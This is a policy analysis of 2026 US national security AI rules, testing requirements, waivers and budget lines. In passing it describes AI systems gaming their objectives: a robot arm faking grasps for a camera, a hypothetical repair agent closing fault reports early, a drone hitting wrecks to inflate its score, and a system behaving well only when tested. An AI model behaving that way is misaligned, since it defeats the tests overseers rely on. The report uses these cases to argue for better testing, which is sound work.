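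The strategy's other uses of the word support the organisational reading. Hegseth described his plan as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan", and told CDAO to ensure that existing guidance "aligns with the directives" in his memorandum. The 2022 plan for Responsible AI used "in alignment with" in the same way. The sentences around the disputed phrase are about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, not how models behave. A little later, Hegseth dismissed "equities", Washington's word for the interests each office defends, and predicted that small teams would "win over process". On this reading, he was telling programme leaders not to wait for every office to agree.

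The organisational reading fits the text somewhat better, but not well enough to rule out the other reading. A careful coder would mark the sentence as ambiguous and not cite it as proof that the Pentagon has knowingly accepted misaligned AI. If Hegseth meant AI alignment, the sentence is the plainest ranking of the dangers in any of these documents, and it places slowness in the race above misalignment. The sentence still affects safety if he meant agreement between offices, because programme leaders may now proceed without the agreement of other offices, some of which employ testers and lawyers. On either reading, he assigned nobody to check whether a system pursues the wrong goal.

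### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It binds the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. In the text published by the White House, he set out four pillars of policy:

- Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay".
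- Adaptation means using commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customising or building systems where those products won't do.
- Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company or adversary can disable them.
- Accountability means no use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, with commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

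Nearly all of the safety policy is in the assurance pillar, because the accountability pillar is about civil liberties and Trump did not mention accidents there. The titles suggest a more even balance between speed and safety than the pillars contain. The table codes the main duties that follow from the pillars.

| Duty | Purpose | Owner | Deadline | Measure | Money or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
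| Change procurement so that new models arrive quickly | Speed | Pentagon and intelligence chiefs | 120 days | The gap between what staff and the public can use | None |
| Plan for more computing power | Speed | The President's science adviser and budget director | 90 days | "Adequate" access | None |
| Include an AI test range in that plan | Safety | The same two officials | None for the range itself | None | Expressly depends on appropriations |
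| Write a policy for AI in national security systems | Safety | An interagency committee and the budget director | 90 days | Must contain reporting requirements | None |
| Write a strategy for AI risk and assurance | Mostly security | Pentagon, intelligence and NSA chiefs | 120 days | White House review | None |
| Research reliability and control | Safety | "Agencies" | None | None | Related work expressly depends on appropriations |
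| End contracts with companies that repeatedly defy the policy | Mostly supplier control | Agency heads | None | A "pattern of conduct" | Loss of contracts |

The coder should work from the White House text, because summaries introduce errors. Small Wars Journal listed the computing plan with a 120-day deadline, but the deadline is 90 days. It also listed a 90-day deadline for the order on ending contracts, which has no deadline.

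Trump gave about as many orders with deadlines on safety as on speed, if the new rules for autonomous weapons and the standard testing methods count as safety orders. Progress on speed is easier to measure, because anyone can check whether an analyst has access to a model as good as those available to consumers. Most of the safety orders with deadlines call for a document, so an agency can comply by producing one, whether or not any system becomes safer.

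### Reliable, robust, controllable and steerable

Trump's definitions are more useful than the pillars for finding out which dangers the memorandum covers. Reliability and robustness both concern accidents. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means doing so in varied circumstances, including conditions outside those the designers intended. An image classifier that fails only in snow may therefore be reliable but not robust.

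A system is controllable if people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". The fighter squadron's repair agent, which closes fault reports early, is controllable if a supervisor can see what it is doing and stop it. Such control limits the damage from both accidents and misalignment, provided that somebody is watching and the system doesn't hide what it does.

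A system is steerable if developers can shape its internal behaviour so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives". This is the closest Trump came to addressing misalignment, but the definition covers only part of the problem. CNAS describes two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. The agent learned to go right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it still went to the edge. This was a failure of steerability, because the researchers had set the correct objective but the agent had learned a different one.

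In another experiment, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The reward was faulty because it depended on what the watchers could see. The repair agent has the same problem. It pursues the target its developers gave it, so it could pass a test of steerability while the squadron's aircraft got worse. A test for misalignment also has to check whether the stated objective is what the commander wanted.

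### Which safety work depends on new money

"Subject to the availability of appropriations" means that agencies carry out an order only as far as Congress funds it. The phrase appears three times in NSPM-11. In the closing provisions, it applies to the whole memorandum, and NSM-25 ended with the same standard clause. Trump repeated it in the sentence about the AI test range and secure computing centres, and in an order to develop "capabilities and best practices" that would keep the agencies in the lead on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. The preceding order, to give priority to research on those qualities, doesn't include the phrase.

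The repetition has little legal effect, since the closing clause already covers everything, but it may show where the drafters expected money to be short. They did not repeat the phrase for the new reserve of outside AI experts or for the exchange of data and models between agencies, which will also cost money. However, a test range is a large construction project, and any administration would expect to need a separate vote in Congress for it. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that safety work ranks lower, and the budget figures are better evidence.

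### Two meanings of assurance

The noun "assurance" appears only twice in NSPM-11, but searching for it can still mislead because its meaning varies. As the title of the third pillar, it covers two demands. Agencies must make sure that AI systems behave reliably and stay under control. They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The other use is in the order for a strategy on AI risk and assurance, whose stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical systems, which are the classic aims of computer security.

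The two demands in the pillar can conflict. Suppose a supplier discovers that its targeting model has started to mistake ambulances for troop carriers. A remote switch would let the company turn the model off within minutes. The same switch would let it cut off an army in the middle of a war, perhaps because its executives disapproved of the war. Trump's rule removes that danger, but the supplier must get approval before it turns off the faulty model.

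The memorandum's most severe sanction requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. It probably addresses the risk that a supplier will restrict or switch off its AI, although as written it would also cover a company that kept delivering unreliable software. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the order as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. It adds that many people consider the order a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

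### What the repeal of NSM-25 removed

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House said in a fact sheet that this was because NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the agencies dependent on single vendors. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that a framework published alongside NSM-25 had prohibited some uses and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones, and that NSPM-11 contains no such framework. EPIC is right about the text, but Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which he wanted to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Whether the safeguards have been removed or only changed depends on that policy.

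The loss is clearer for failure analysis. In NSM-25, Biden told the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to develop procedures for sharing information when a contractor's AI system showed safety risks, though he set no deadline. In NSPM-11, Trump defined "AI incident response" as the detection, analysis and repair of problems that include "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". That would cover much of failure analysis, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text, so no official has a published duty to carry it out. The classified annex may assign one. The public text does name who must give priority to intelligence on foreign AI.

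### Speed over caution, or both at once

Small Wars Journal described NSPM-11 as a "decisive shift" from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. It noted that Trump had kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment. It also considered enforcement of the civil liberties rules weak, since commanders and agency heads would in effect supervise themselves.

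Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, disagreed. He wrote that the memorandum treats "speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He argued that the government depends on models it cannot build, so it has to develop its own means of checking them: standard tests, a test range, independent evaluation and skilled staff. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, found more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, gave a favourable first reaction for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, emphasising the updated military policies and the technical talent.

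The coding supports Nguyen on what Trump ordered, because the dated duties fall on both sides, but it supports Small Wars Journal on what officials will feel pressed to do. Outsiders can measure whether the speed duties are met, while much of the research and infrastructure that Nguyen relies on has no date and still needs money from Congress. Hegseth's January strategy also adds monthly reports on speed, but no matching reports on failures or unfinished tests.

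Trump told agency heads to bring all their policies into line with the memorandum once its follow-up guidance was out, and to review them every year. That includes Hegseth's strategy. If the Pentagon added a count of failures and unfinished tests to the monthly reports, the Deputy Secretary would see safety and speed together, which would be good evidence for Nguyen's view. Small Wars Journal will have the stronger argument if the reports still cover only speed, adoption and impact after the first yearly review.

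## How to read testing requirements and waivers

Hegseth listed testing among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate, but he cannot eliminate all of it because Congress wrote some of the Pentagon's testing requirements into law. Officials and engineers wrote the rest. How easily a programme can skip a test depends mostly on the kind of document that contains the requirement.

### How hard each kind of rule is to escape

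| Where the requirement stands | Example | Who can set it aside | Trace an outsider might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No full production of a major weapon before operational testing | Congress, or an official whom the law names | A certification or report to Congress |
| Directive | Senior review of autonomous weapons | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, and perhaps the Barrier Removal Board | A notice to congressional committees |
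| Manual | Procedures for an operational test of an AI system | The office that issued it, or a superior | Usually none |
| Guidebook | Advice on choosing test data | Anyone, because it is only advice | None |
| Contract clause | Access to a supplier's model for testers | The contracting officer and the supplier together | An amendment, seldom public |

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. Officials must follow a Pentagon manual and may ignore a guidebook, but "guidance" can be either. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had approved guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8. A reader can judge how binding such guidance is by comparing how often "must" and "should" appear in it. Even strictly worded guidance isn't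 a statute, so a higher official can waive it.

Contract clauses fit the order least well. A court can enforce a clause against a supplier that keeps testers away from its model, but the clause doesn't oblige the Pentagon to test anything. Clauses can also remove a check. The Department of War strategy gave purchasing officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, so suppliers could no longer forbid particular military uses, even those for which they know their model is unreliable.

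### What the law requires, and of whom

The strongest rule bars a major weapons programme from entering full production before operational testing. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as such a test, so the maker of an AI-guided drone can't satisfy the law with simulator flights alone, even if they help find faults. The law also bars the contractor's staff from taking part in the test, except in jobs they would do in a real war.

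Live-fire testing has the narrower purpose of measuring damage and injury. Testers fire real munitions at a vehicle to learn what breaks and who gets hurt, or fire a new missile at a realistic target to learn how much damage it does. Congress had armour and warheads in mind when it required these tests. Such a test could show what a missile does to a lorry, but not whether the missile's software had chosen the right target.

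Much military AI falls outside both requirements. Congress created a fast-track route for prototypes and systems that can be ready within about five years, and later a route for software. It excluded programmes on either route from the legal category of major programmes, though the testing director, DOT&E, can still choose to oversee any of them. The law applies even less to a commercial model that the Pentagon buys as a service, because the main legal barrier comes when a system moves from small early batches to full production. A subscription has neither stage, and the company may replace the model overnight.

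### Directive 3000.09, step by step

Programmes that escape the statute must still follow the Pentagon's own rules, and for weapons the most important is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It applies to every part of the Pentagon and to every way of buying a weapon. The 2023 version, which the Department of Defense published in full, can be read as a series of questions about a particular system, such as a drone that hunts armoured vehicles.

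The directive covers an armed drone. It doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or any system that isn't a weapon, such as the squadron's repair agent.

Targeting software is harder to classify. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, inside a system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. As long as an officer selects each target from such a list, the weapons that strike those targets are semi-autonomous at most, however much the officer relies on the list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

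**Is it autonomous?** Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone is semi-autonomous if the operator sends it after one formation of five tanks, but autonomous if the operator sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, because a type of tank is not a specific group. The same airframe could be either, depending on its software and orders, and a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous.

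Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or deployed drones against attacking objects such as missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. Purchasing rules should require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. These records would help anyone studying how readily programmes avoid the review, but the Pentagon doesn't routinely publish them.

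The tank-hunting drone needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Early scientific work comes before either review. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023, told reporters that it doesn't cover science and technology work or prohibit any particular weapon.

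The officials check that a testing plan exists at the first review and check the results at the second. The tests must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a system to detect changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could lead to failure. If the drone cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for new instructions.

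These requirements leave room for judgement. Officials must minimise failures. The directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no number for "acceptable". That is sensible for a rule that covers both a decoy and a cruise missile, though two drones with very different error rates could both pass.

**What happens when the software changes?** A new version needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Engineers must also test later changes for damage to critical safety features. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters a lot for a drone whose maker updates its software every fortnight.

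In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive it. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so the drone's developers would still have to test it, but no senior official would have to confirm that they had.

If the drone programme is too small for DOT&E oversight, the service that wants the weapon also decides whether its trial went well enough to submit it for fielding. The senior review is then the main check from outside that service, so a waiver is more serious for a small programme than for a large one.

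Outsiders cannot tell how often any of this happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through the review, and that as of March 2019 none had needed to. The directive was then more than six years old. The services may have built no such weapons in that time, or they may have kept their designs inside the exemptions, which would be a success for the directive if it led them to leave target selection to people.

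### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House gave Hegseth until September 3, 2026 to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. A fiscal 2024 law requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members may know about a change before the public does.

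Yearly review is a large change in itself. Horowitz attributed the 2023 revision to a requirement that the Pentagon reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and he called the changes fairly minor. Yearly revision would let officials add tests for faults that nobody had thought of in 2023, but also remove tests that slow a favoured programme.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in June that 90 days might be too short to assess how the changes would affect American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets. He also pointed out that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. On this argument, poor testing is both a safety problem and a weakness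 that a rival could exploit.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure. Definitions will probably matter more than any other part of a new directive. If the Pentagon broadened "specific target group" to include every tank of one model, the drone in the valley would become semi-autonomous and no longer need senior approval, even if the wording on testing and waivers stayed the same.

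### What AI testers measure, and whether misalignment would show

Two Pentagon documents are specifically about testing AI. Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook from February 2025 gives engineers advice on developmental testing.

AI needs its own testing guidance because it breaks some assumptions of ordinary weapons testing. Those tests assume that a weapon stays the same after its trials and that small changes usually have small effects, as when a slightly heavier shell lands slightly shorter. But an image classifier can change with every update, and a little snow may turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the system. They need images that the developers did not use in training and that resemble the places where troops will fight. They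 also have to measure how performance falls as conditions change, check whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and watch the operators, who may trust a fluent system too much or ignore a good one.

Most of this work concerns accident risk. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring a test for misalignment when it calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". If developers trained the tank-hunting drone to maximise confirmed hits, it might learn to attack wrecks, which look like tanks and never move. Like the repair agent, it would pass a test scored on its developers' own measure, but it would fail one that counted how many working enemy tanks were left.

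The directive's demand could lead testers to count the tanks, but another provision favours using the developers' measure. It requires tests to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", and in this case the design requirement is faulty. Operational testing is more likely than laboratory testing to catch the problem because it examines whether a unit can do its job with the weapon. It would still miss a system that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested, and the directive has no explicit test for that.

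A reader can judge whether a test plan would detect misalignment by checking whether it measures success with something other than the score used in training, and whether the trial gives the system a realistic chance to cheat. For the repair agent, testers could count the aircraft on the flight line that start. Neither step requires new science, but both require someone with the authority to lengthen the trial.

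### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy works against that authority. In it, he told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute and refer obstacles it cannot remove to the Deputy Secretary. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that barriers in areas including test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

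Read literally, the board's power covers everything in the earlier table except statutes and the supplier's side of a contract. It would include Directive 3000.09, because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than law. But under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review. The board could argue that a later order from the Secretary overrides a directive signed by a deputy. The policy office could answer that the specific rule survives because Hegseth gave a general power and did not mention the directive. The Pentagon could settle the question with one sentence in the updated directive.

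The under secretary who runs the board also supervises CDAO, which is supposed to get AI into use quickly. Under Directive 3000.09, this official oversees standards for developmental testing and signs the first senior review of an autonomous weapon. One person can therefore set a test, answer for the schedule it delays, and run the board that may waive the test. Combining these jobs could help if the under secretary used them to replace a bad test with a better one, but no other office has to agree.

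The board doesn't appear to publish its decisions, so its existence is better evidence of declared priority than of revealed priority. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting to clear away old barriers, but their account is too general to show whether the board has cut duplicate paperwork or field trials. A useful public record would list each requirement waived, the system, how long the waiver lasts, and what testers did instead. Without the last item, readers couldn't tell a waiver that replaced a six-week paper review with a one-week field trial from one that replaced the review with nothing.

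### A new commercial model in 30 days

Hegseth's rule that new models should reach users within 30 days of public release shows how these requirements work together. Suppose a company releases a language model on March 1. The Pentagon wants staff to be using it to draft reports by March 31, and a contractor wants to use it to select targets for an armed drone.

| Check | Drafting reports | Selecting the drone's targets | Who could waive it |
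|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing under the statute | Doesn't apply | Applies if the drone is a major programme entering full production | Only Congress |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Doesn't apply | Applies, unless an earlier approval or an exemption covers it | The Deputy Secretary |
| Testing under Directive 3000.09 | Doesn't apply | Applies | Perhaps the board |
| Review under the law of war | Doesn't apply as a weapon | Applies | The board might waive the paperwork, but nobody can waive the law |
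| Security permit to run on a network | Applies | Applies | Officials can accept another office's permit, and the board may waive steps not set by law |
| Responsible AI policy | Applies | Applies | The board |

The only firm requirement for a model that drafts reports is computer security. The Pentagon has no legal duty to find out how often the model invents facts before three million people can use it. The drone faces many more checks, and three senior officials are unlikely to complete a new review in 30 days unless they prepared it in advance.

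A month is still enough time to learn a lot about the drafting model. On the first day, testers could run it and its predecessor on thousands of stored questions with known answers to see where the new model does worse. In the first week, specialists could try to trick it into revealing secrets or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Then 40 analysts could each check 20 of its answers a day for ten working days, or 8,000 in total.

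By a statistical rule of thumb, testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 8,000 answers without a serious error, that limit is about one in 2,700. If a tenth of the Pentagon's three million staff each asked the model one question a day, an error rate within that limit could still mean more than 100 serious errors daily. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the same analysts would need 300,000 clean answers, which would take them 375 working days.

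Even these figures hold only if the test questions resemble the real ones. A test with no questions about snow, for example, can't measure performance in snow. Thirty days is also too short to show habits that form slowly, such as analysts gradually ceasing to check answers. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite this kind of deference. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those numbers probably don't describe the newest models, but the range is wide enough to justify testing each model on the task it will do.

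The rule is also a little looser than critics suggest. Hegseth ordered CDAO to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can reach users within 30 days, but he didn't require every model to go into use. CDAO could therefore reject a bad model on day 29 and still obey him, though it would have to explain the delay to superiors who receive monthly figures on speed. It could also ask suppliers for access before public release. Four weeks of early access would nearly double the time available for testing without moving the deadline.

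### The case that old testing rules cause delay without adding safety

Some of the rules that the board may waive probably should be waived. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the 30-day rule but think many of the non-statutory barriers were "long overdue for removal". They describe the traditional approach as "test now, deploy forever", which suits a fixed, single-task system but not a general model that changes constantly. If a trial takes nine months and the supplier replaces the model every three, the final report certifies a version that nobody uses any more. During the trial, troops have worked with an older model that may make more mistakes.

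Repeated security permits are an even better target. Once one office has examined a model on a secret network, a second office may learn little by repeating the examination on a similar network. Accepting the first permit would free the second office's experts to study something new. Delay can also kill people directly. A base that waits a year for software that spots attack drones is exposed for that year, and its commander might reasonably accept a few false alarms to get the software sooner. For this reason, Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of bases and ships from senior review.

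This is a strong argument for changing how models are tested, but a much weaker one for testing them less. A model that changes every three months needs automatic checks at each change, monitoring during use and people who can switch it off, all of which require money and staff time. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026 without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. They also warn that operators will bypass a system if nobody has mapped how it fails, which may cancel out the time saved in testing.

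It is still unclear whether the new rules make projects faster. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's seven priority projects, and had not commented on their status by mid-August. The projects had the Secretary's support and a board to remove obstacles, so testing requirements can hardly have been the only thing delaying them. They might still have been slower under the old rules.

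### Standard methods and a test range

NSPM-11 contains two orders that could reduce the conflict between speed and testing. One gave Hegseth, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3, 2026 to submit standard TEVV methods for AI in national security. If all the agencies used the same methods, one could build on another's results instead of starting again. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. That is a fair criticism of its general assurance policy, but this order names officials and sets a deadline.

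The public may not learn whether the officials met the October 3 deadline. They had to send the methods to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review before publication, which is required only "where appropriate". Silence after that date could mean a missed deadline, a long review or a classified document. When the methods do appear, their most revealing feature will be whether they measure behaviour as well as security. The memorandum specifically mentions checking that a system conforms to requirements and maintaining high-security systems. A method limited to those subjects could confirm that nobody had tampered with the repair agent without detecting that it was still closing fault reports early.

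The planned AI test range is further off and is unlikely to open by the end of 2026. The computing plan that "should include" it was due on September 3, and Congress would still have to fund the range. The first solid evidence of the range would be a budget line that names a site and a manager.

### What Congress has added

Congress has begun to write AI assessment requirements into law, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive those. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, ordered the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common framework covering areas such as performance, testing and security, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. A Deputy Secretary can still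 grant waivers, but repeated use of them will be harder to keep secret.

These dates fit poorly with a 30-day cycle for new models. A supplier that releases a model every three months could release about six between the start of 2026 and the deadline for the framework, and the Pentagon can use all of them in the meantime. The law therefore requires that the major systems eventually be assessed, but it leaves checks before first use mainly to policy, which the board can waive.

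The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished in June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. People would have to be able to intervene or stop the weapons, which would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would let an investigator find out why the drone had attacked a wreck. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so the committee's members evidently thought legal limits were compatible with wider use.

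The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is the most direct provision for failure analysis in any of these documents, and "unintended behavior" is broad enough to include misalignment. The committee's approval did not make any of this law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the act on December 8. Readers can check whether that text includes the repository and the legal duty of senior review, and whether it allows the Secretary to waive them.

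Another provision in the Senate committee's draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimise failures. The Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

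## How to measure spending on capability and on testing

The two-thirds cut to DOT&E appears in the R-1, a list of research programmes that the Pentagon sends to Congress with each yearly budget request. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) covers fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. An outsider can use it to compare what the Pentagon wants to spend on new military systems with what it wants to spend on DOT&E, the office that oversees their testing. The list is easy to misread because RDT&E stands for research, development, test and evaluation, but most of the money pays for development.

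### How to read a line of the R-1

The R-1 divides research money into seven *appropriations*, each for one broad purpose. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force have one each. A fifth, called Defense-Wide, pays for the Secretary's office and for agencies such as DARPA, which funds high-risk research. The sixth is for the Golden Dome missile shield. The seventh, for operational test and evaluation, pays for DOT&E, so that office's money is easier to follow than most.

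Lines within an appropriation are grouped into *budget activities*, numbered roughly by stage of development. Activity 1 is basic research, activity 4 covers prototypes, and activity 7 pays for improvements to systems that troops already use. Activity 6, management support, is out of sequence because it covers test ranges and general overheads.

Each line is a *programme element* with its own code. The letters at the end show who manages the money: A is the Army, E is DARPA, D8Z is the Secretary's office and OTE is DOT&E. If the letters change from one year to the next but the digits don't, the work has probably moved to another office.

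The columns show *actual* sums for fiscal 2025, which has ended, *enacted* sums that Congress voted for 2026, and *requested* sums that the President wants for 2027.

The figures for 2026 and 2027 also separate discretionary money, which comes from yearly appropriations, from mandatory money. The mandatory money depends on a law passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. The 2026 mandatory column shows how the Pentagon planned to spend money that Congress had already provided in a 2025 law, while the 2027 column shows money that Congress would have to provide in a new one.

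### The main calculation

The R-1 lists amounts in thousands of dollars. For 2026, it shows 336,143 for operational test and evaluation and 210,385,030 for all RDT&E. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.160%, or about 16 cents in every $100. For 2027, the amounts are 112,365 and 343,688,921, and the share is 0.033%, or about 3 cents in every $100.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
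|---|---|---|---|
| All RDT&E | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion | +63% |
| Discretionary RDT&E | $144.9 billion | $218.8 billion | +51% |
| Operational test and evaluation | $336.1 million | $112.4 million | −67% |
| Its share of all RDT&E | 0.160% | 0.033% | Down by four-fifths |
| Its share of discretionary RDT&E | 0.232% | 0.051% | Down by almost four-fifths |

The discretionary row is the safer comparison because all of DOT&E's funding is discretionary and Congress may never provide the mandatory part of the total. Using the total instead gives much the same result.

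The cut accounts for only about half of the fall in share. If DOT&E had kept its $336.1 million while the total grew as requested, its share would still have fallen from 0.160% to 0.098%. The cut lowers it further, to 0.033%. To keep its 2026 share, the office would have needed about $549 million.

The change is also sudden. An earlier R-1 from the Department of Defense shows $336.7 million for the account in 2024 and $348.7 million in 2025. For 2026, the administration requested $416.1 million, including $98 million from reconciliation. Congress approved $18 million more than the discretionary part of that request, but the Pentagon planned to give the account none of the reconciliation money. The 2027 request came after Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions not required by law, and it is little more than a quarter of the same administration's 2026 request.

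The account had three lines in 2026. The main one, also called Operational Test and Evaluation, falls from $151.5 million to $101.4 million. Live-fire testing falls from $108.1 million to $11.0 million. The third line, which had $76.5 million, disappears. According to *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*, a summary of the budget text on the commercial website HigherGov, the third line paid for work such as modernising test policy and methods across the department. New methods for testing AI would fit that description, so losing this line may matter more for AI than the larger cut to live-fire testing.

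Some live-fire work has probably moved to the Secretary's office, which receives $9.0 million through a new budget line called Live Fire Testing. The new line's code has the same digits as the old one but ends in D8Z. Including that money reduces the overall cut from 67% to 64%.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The R-1 also has a line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones and other autonomous systems. DAWG grew out of Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). Members of Congress criticised Replicator for slow progress, and the Pentagon dissolved it into DAWG in late 2025. Because Replicator was meant to counter China, it is fair to count DAWG as spending on capability against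 a rival.

In 2026, DAWG had $225.9 million, about a third less than DOT&E. The 2027 request for DAWG is $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s bet on autonomous warfare* notes that this exceeds the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps. DAWG accounts for about 41% of the requested increase in RDT&E.

The request for DAWG is 486 times the request for DOT&E, but that ratio compares a programme that develops drones with an office that reviews other people's tests. DAWG will also have to pay for tests of its own systems. If it spent 1% of its request on them, that would be $546 million, nearly five times DOT&E's entire request. The R-1 doesn't break the line down, so the true share could be well above or below 1%.

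The DAWG line also isn't a measure of spending on AI, since a drone needs a motor and an airframe as well as software. Official totals vary with what they include. DefenseScoop reported a request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, and about $54 billion for autonomous systems. The Department of War's briefing, *FY2027 Budget Request*, gives a total of more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them. These totals probably overlap, so adding them together could count some money twice.

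### How much depends on a reconciliation bill

Only $1.0 billion of the DAWG request is discretionary. The other $53.6 billion, or 98%, depends on a new reconciliation law. All of DAWG's 2026 money came from the 2025 reconciliation law, so the group had no regular funding that year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) described the department's reliance on reconciliation as a bet.

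If Congress does not approve the mandatory money, most of the growth in the research budget would disappear. RDT&E would be $218.8 billion, only 4% more than the 2026 total. DAWG would have $1.0 billion, which is still more than four times its 2026 sum and nine times the request for DOT&E. The cut to DOT&E would still go ahead because it is in the discretionary request, so Congress could leave the testing office with a third of its money without paying for most of the drones.

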